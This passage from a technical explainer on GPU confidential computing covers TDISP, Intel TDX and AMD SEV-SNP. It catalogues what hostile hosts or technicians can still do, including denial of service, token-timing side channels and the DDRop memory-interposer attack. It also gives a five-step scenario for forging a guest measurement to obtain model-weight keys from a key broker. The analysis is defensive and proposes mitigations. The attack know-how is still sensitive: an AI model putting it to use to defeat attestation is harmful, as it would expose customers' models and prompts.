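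The critics have the better argument about how much firmware a guest should have to trust. The GPU computes on plaintext, so the guest must trust its compute units and memory controls. But that doesn't explain why code with another purpose, such as managing clock speeds, should be able to read a customer's prompts. The comparison with processors is partly fair, but it also means that a guest with a TDISP GPU must trust two large closed components instead of one.

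### Would the proposed remedies work?

A smaller DSM would address the complaint most directly. The manufacturer would put locking, key storage, memory isolation and erasure in a small component and treat the remaining firmware as untrusted. This works only if the remaining firmware can't reach the guest's data. It would fail on the H100, because the GSP encrypts data leaving protected memory and decrypts data entering it. TDISP could take over that encryption, but the guest would still have to trust the GSP if it controlled which memory each program can use. The small component would need hardware that checks those decisions, and outsiders can't add it. Gu and colleagues mention Graviton, a 2018 research design that changed the GPU's command processor. Its inventors could evaluate it only in emulation because NVIDIA's GPUs are proprietary.

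Publishing the source code would help outsiders find mistakes. The H100 study supports this, since the researchers found problems in the driver code they could read but had to guess about CUDA. But an open root of trust covers only the GPU's identity, its measurements and the first part of its startup. It wouldn't show whether a closed resource manager isolates tenants properly. Customers would also need a way to reproduce the firmware from its source, so they could match the published code to the digest their GPU reports.

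An outside audit can cover code that the manufacturer wants to keep secret. Google's security teams published reviews of the AMD Secure Processor in 2022 and Intel TDX in 2023, both of which Gu and colleagues cite, so processor makers have already accepted this kind of scrutiny. Researchers later published new attacks on both companies' technologies, which shows that a review finds only some flaws. NVIDIA evaluates some firmware itself. In a post about the management controllers in its DGX H100 servers, it calls its security evaluation rigorous, even for parts from other companies. That evaluation is useful, but customers can't check its results as they could those of a published review.

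An auditor could sign the digest of each firmware release it reviewed, and a guest could use attestation to refuse any other release. But every security fix changes the digest, so a guest that accepted only audited firmware might have to stay on a release with a known flaw until the auditor had reviewed the new one. Its policy would therefore need an exception for urgent fixes.

Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a design obeys a rule in every possible case, suits TDISP's core because the protocol has four states and a short list of permitted changes between them. A manufacturer could realistically prove that an interface never performs DMA in CONFIG_LOCKED, or that it starts only with the nonce from its latest lock. Proving that a stop erases all of a guest's data would be much harder, because the proof would have to cover every cache, register and queue that might hold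 a copy. Verification becomes more practical as the DSM gets smaller. Proofs also rest on assumptions about the hardware, and Rowhammer breaks the assumption that memory keeps its contents until something writes to it.

Customers can't make these changes themselves, but they can reduce what a compromised GPU could reach. A guest that runs a model doesn't need to hold the signing keys for the company's software or the passwords to its databases. If those are in a separate virtual machine without a GPU, faulty GPU firmware could still expose the model and the prompts, but it would have no direct path to the keys or passwords.

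## What can a hostile host or someone with physical access still do?

Suppose now that the GPU's firmware is honest and free of flaws. The guest still runs on a server that the host controls, and a technician may be able to open the case. TDISP has a specific defence against most of what these attackers might try:

| What the attacker does | What stops it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attaches a counterfeit GPU | The device must prove that it holds the private key for a certificate from the manufacturer | The guest rejects the device |
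| Presents another GPU's evidence as this one's | The TSM takes its digests from the session with the attached GPU | The digests don't match |
| Maps the guest's addresses to the wrong device pages | On AMD and Arm systems, the TSM compares each page with the interface report | The TSM refuses the page |
| Changes the configuration after the check | The DSM monitors the locked settings, and each new lock has a new nonce | The interface enters ERROR, and the guest must check it again |
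| Reads traffic on the link | IDE encrypts the data in packets | The attacker can't read the data, but can still see most of each packet's header, its size and its timing |
| Alters, replays or drops packets on the link | IDE authenticates packets and keeps count of them | The stream fails, and the interface enters ERROR |
| Sends requests to the GPU's protected memory | The GPU requires the bound stream and the T bit | The GPU rejects the requests |
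| Takes the GPU back while it holds the guest's data | The GPU must erase the data before it returns to CONFIG_UNLOCKED | The host gets an empty GPU |

Attacks on the link are a practical concern. Gu and colleagues cite studies from 2020 and 2021 in which researchers reconstructed deep-learning models by listening to memory and PCI Express buses. They think encrypting both buses makes such attacks harder, but they don't rule them out.

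Most of these defences work by refusing a request or stopping the interface. They protect the guest's data, but the guest may lose access to the GPU.

### Refusing service

TDISP doesn't protect against denial of service. A single write to a base address register or one damaged packet is enough to stop a job.

The guest can limit how much work it loses by saving encrypted checkpoints. If it stores them on the host's disks, the host can delete them or return an older one, which still decrypts correctly. The guest therefore needs to record its latest checkpoint's number somewhere the host can't change it, such as with the key broker. Keeping a copy with a second provider protects against deletion.

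Repeated failures are suspicious, even if each one seems to come from a bad cable. Every restart makes the guest repeat some work, which gives the host another chance to time the same computation. A guest could restart automatically a few times, then wait for its owner to decide whether to restart again.

### Blocking or delaying error notices

The guest may not learn promptly that its GPU has failed. In Intel's device guide, the device either reports an error in reply to a request or records it in a register, so software has to check for errors. The guest makes these checks through the host, which carries the device's messages and controls what the guest sees in the configuration registers.

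An interrupt would be faster, but an interface in ERROR can send only ordinary interrupts, which the host can block, delay or imitate.

TDISP's optional trusted interrupts cover only the path from the device to the processor. The hypervisor usually delivers the interrupt to the guest. *Devlore* (2024), a study of interrupt protection for confidential virtual machines, states that Intel's and AMD's implementations check these deliveries, but can only allow or deny all device interrupts together. It also states that TDISP doesn't deal with device interrupts at all, which is too strong given trusted interrupts.

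The host could make the guest use bad results by delaying an error notice. Suppose the GPU fails while writing a result into private memory, and the host hides the error and sends the guest the interrupt that normally marks a finished job. A driver that relies on this interrupt would read a half-written result, or one left over from an earlier job.

The guest can prevent this by having the GPU write a completion marker with the job's number into private memory after the results. The host can't write there, and a failed GPU may not perform DMA, so the guest treats a job without a marker as unfinished.

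The guest also needs a deadline. When a job runs late, the guest can read a register that never legitimately contains all ones, or request the interface's state with GET_DEVICE_INTERFACE_STATE. The host can withhold the reply but can't forge it. Intel's guide gives a device one second to respond through its mailbox. If the guest gets no reply for much longer than that, it should treat the GPU as lost and hold back any output that depends on the job.

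### Observing timing and volume

IDE authenticates packet headers but doesn't encrypt them, except for some fields when both ends use an optional feature. Someone monitoring the link can therefore see each request's type, size and timing, and usually its address. Software that serves language models often copies each new token to the processor as soon as the GPU produces it, so a 300-token answer would cause about 300 small transfers. These would take about 1.7 seconds at the 5.63 milliseconds per token measured in the June 2026 benchmark. An observer could use this pattern to estimate the length of the answer, and perhaps the length of the prompt from the transfer before the answer. This is an inference from how the software works, and serving many users at once would make the pattern harder to detect.

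The guest can pad transfers to a fixed size, send them at fixed intervals or return tokens in groups. With groups of 32, the same answer would need only ten transfers, but the user would wait about 0.18 seconds for each group. These measures achieve little if the guest then sends each token separately over the network, because the host can observe the same timing there.

The processor also has timing leaks. Researchers from the University of California San Diego, the German security institute CISPA and Google found that a malicious host can infer a guest's data by observing shared parts of the processor, such as its caches. The attack works when the guest's memory accesses depend on secret data. In its response, *TDXRay* (2026), Intel recommends writing guest software that avoids this. TDISP can't prevent the attack, because software on the processor handles a prompt before it reaches the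 GPU. The step that divides text into tokens would need particular care, since it looks up pieces of the prompt in a table.

Someone with physical access can also measure a GPU's electromagnetic emissions, which padding the link traffic would not hide. Gu and colleagues cite a 2022 study of such emissions from NVIDIA GPUs.

### Why the processor has to be sound

All of these defences assume that the TSM works correctly. If an attacker takes it over, the guest can't detect this through TDISP. They depend just as much on the guest being secure. Gu and colleagues point out that the guest has full authority to configure the GPU, so an attacker who controls the guest also defeats the GPU's protection.

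This part of the system has had serious flaws. Intel reports that a joint review of TDX with Microsoft examined 29 attack vectors and confirmed six vulnerabilities. Three of them broke TDX's central guarantee to guests by letting an attacker either forge a guest's attestation data or take over the TDX module, which is Intel's TSM. In an August advisory, Intel (2026) rated further flaws in the module as high severity and announced firmware updates for them.

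*Mior* (2026) describes a similar problem in AMD's processors, which a hostile host can exploit entirely in software. The AMD Secure Processor passes its startup checks, but critical memory protections remain uninitialised. The host can then read and change a guest's memory or forge valid attestation reports.

These protections include the page-ownership table, which AMD's version of TDISP also uses to check GPU mappings. An attacker who defeats the table could therefore probably also defeat the check for swapped register pages, although this is an inference.

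Firmware updates can fix some of these flaws, and attestation can show whether a server has the update. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists the minimum security version that each affected processor family should report after the update. A key broker can refuse any server that reports a lower version.

### DDRop and forged processor evidence

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a physical attack, disclosed in September 2026, that exposes a problem in the design of the memory protection itself. The attack uses a small circuit board, called an interposer, placed between the processor and a memory module. The board discards chosen writes, so the memory keeps its old contents. These still decrypt correctly, and the processor accepts them as current.

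Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP encrypt a guest's memory but don't verify that it holds the latest value, a property called freshness. IDE detects replayed packets on the link to the GPU, but the memory bus has no equivalent protection. The June 2026 benchmark paper credited Intel's hardware with detecting replayed memory contents, but DDRop shows that this detection fails against an attacker on the memory bus.

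The parts for one interposer system cost $159 when bought for a batch of ten. The attacker must already control the host's software and needs brief physical access once to install the board. The attack then runs from software. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers consider DDRop the first attack of its kind to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system rather than only read its data.

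The results depend partly on how the server protects TDX memory. Logical integrity is the default mode, and cryptographic integrity is a stronger option.

| Result on Intel TDX | Logical integrity | Cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker puts a victim's guest into debug mode and copies its memory in plaintext | Yes | No |
| The attacker's own guest obtains a valid report with a trusted guest's launch measurement | Yes | Yes |

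Each attempt to enable debug mode has a 50% chance of success. The attacker can then restore the victim's original data, and the victim keeps running with its attestation status unchanged.

The second result matters more to a remote service. The launch measurement identifies the software a guest started with. If that measurement is forged, a guest containing a backdoor gets a genuine signature from the processor and passes as trusted software. DDRop also interferes with protected guests on AMD's processors, but De Meulemeester and colleagues report forged evidence only for TDX.

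The researchers informed Intel and AMD before publication. Both companies had stated their position on such attacks in October 2025, after researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed TEE.fail, which used a memory interposer to extract attestation keys from processors. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD announced no plans for a mitigation because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel also treated physical interposers as out of scope in *TEE.fail* (2025).

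This differs from TDISP, whose threat model includes people with physical access to the PCI Express link. A technician who can't read the data on the link to the GPU may still be able to attack the memory modules in the same server.

### What a forged guest could obtain

The DDRop case studies concern the processor and its guests. What the attack would mean for a GPU and a key broker is an inference from how TDISP and key release work. Suppose a dishonest operator has a customer's encrypted model weights on disk and wants the key:

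1. The operator starts a guest that leaks any secret it receives, and forges its launch measurement to match the customer's approved software.
2. The guest locks, checks and starts a genuine GPU. TDISP doesn't require the GPU to verify which guest it is working for.
3. The guest requests the key. The processor signs a report containing the false measurement, the broker's nonce and the guest's public key. The GPU signs its true measurements with the same nonce.
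4. The broker finds both sets of evidence valid and sends the key, encrypted for the operator's guest.
5. The operator decrypts the weights.

With a forged guest, the operator gains little from the GPU itself, because the GPU has erased the previous guest's data. But the operator also gets valid evidence to show the broker, and the main loss occurs when the broker releases the key. Schambach and colleagues' additional check on the application wouldn't prevent this, because it relies on a kernel module that the boot measurements are supposed to identify. Users who rely on attestation to decide where to send their prompts could also send them to the operator's guest.

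In the default TDX mode, the operator could instead wait until the customer's real guest has received the key and then use debug mode to copy it from memory.

TEE.fail, which steals processor keys, provides the closest tested evidence. Attackers can also use the stolen keys to undermine NVIDIA's GPU attestation, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*. An attacker with a stolen key can sign false reports on another machine until the processor maker revokes the key, whereas DDRop requires a tampered server to produce the report.

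A broker could respond by checking where the server is. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) proposes extending attestation to show that a machine is in a trusted cloud data centre. This would help against outsiders who tamper with their own servers. But customers would have to trust the provider's building and staff, which many adopt confidential computing to avoid. De Meulemeester and colleagues list dishonest insiders, tampering during delivery and legal compulsion among the ways an attacker might get access. All providers would also have to follow the same procedure. The paper describes processors that resist physical attacks as a less likely solution, because they would need new designs.

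Until then, a model owner can choose TDX servers with cryptographic integrity, which protects a running guest from the debug attack but not the broker from forged evidence. The owner can also restrict keys to a list of servers whose physical security it has reason to trust. This list still helps against DDRop because the attack changes the guest's measurement but not the identity of the processor that signs the report.

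### Should the GPU authenticate the host side?

Normally, the device proves its identity to the TSM, but the TSM doesn't prove its identity to the device. *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) describes a more symmetrical aim, in which the guest and the device each verify the other's identity and measurements. The standard leaves authentication by the device optional, and Intel's device guide suggests two ways to add it:

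- The TSM presents a certificate based on the processor's attestation evidence while the session is being set up.
- The TSM authenticates the device first. The device then authenticates the processor, the TSM and possibly the guest, using a method specific to that implementation.

This check has little benefit for an ordinary rented GPU. Without it, the host could pose as a TSM, open its own session with the GPU and start an interface, but it would only get an empty GPU. The customer's guest would refuse that GPU because the guest relies on the real TSM, which has no session with the GPU and can't confirm its evidence.

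The check matters more for a device that holds secrets before the guest starts using it. Intel's guide mentions hardware security modules, which store keys and perform operations with them. A module that doesn't authenticate the host side might use its keys for an impostor. The same concern would apply to an accelerator that already held a company's model.

Mutual authentication could also help a remote verifier, which has trouble confirming that the processor's and the GPU's evidence came from the same server. A GPU that had authenticated the TSM could include the TSM's identity in its signed evidence. Device makers and verifiers would have to agree on a format for that evidence.

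However, the GPU would need root certificates for every supported processor maker, current reference values and revocation information. It would probably have to get updates through the host, and the code to process them would add to the firmware that the guest must trust. The check also wouldn't stop DDRop, because the GPU would receive the same false but validly signed report that the key broker receives. It is therefore reasonable to leave the check optional for GPUs that hold no secrets at startup, but a device with secrets of its own should require it.
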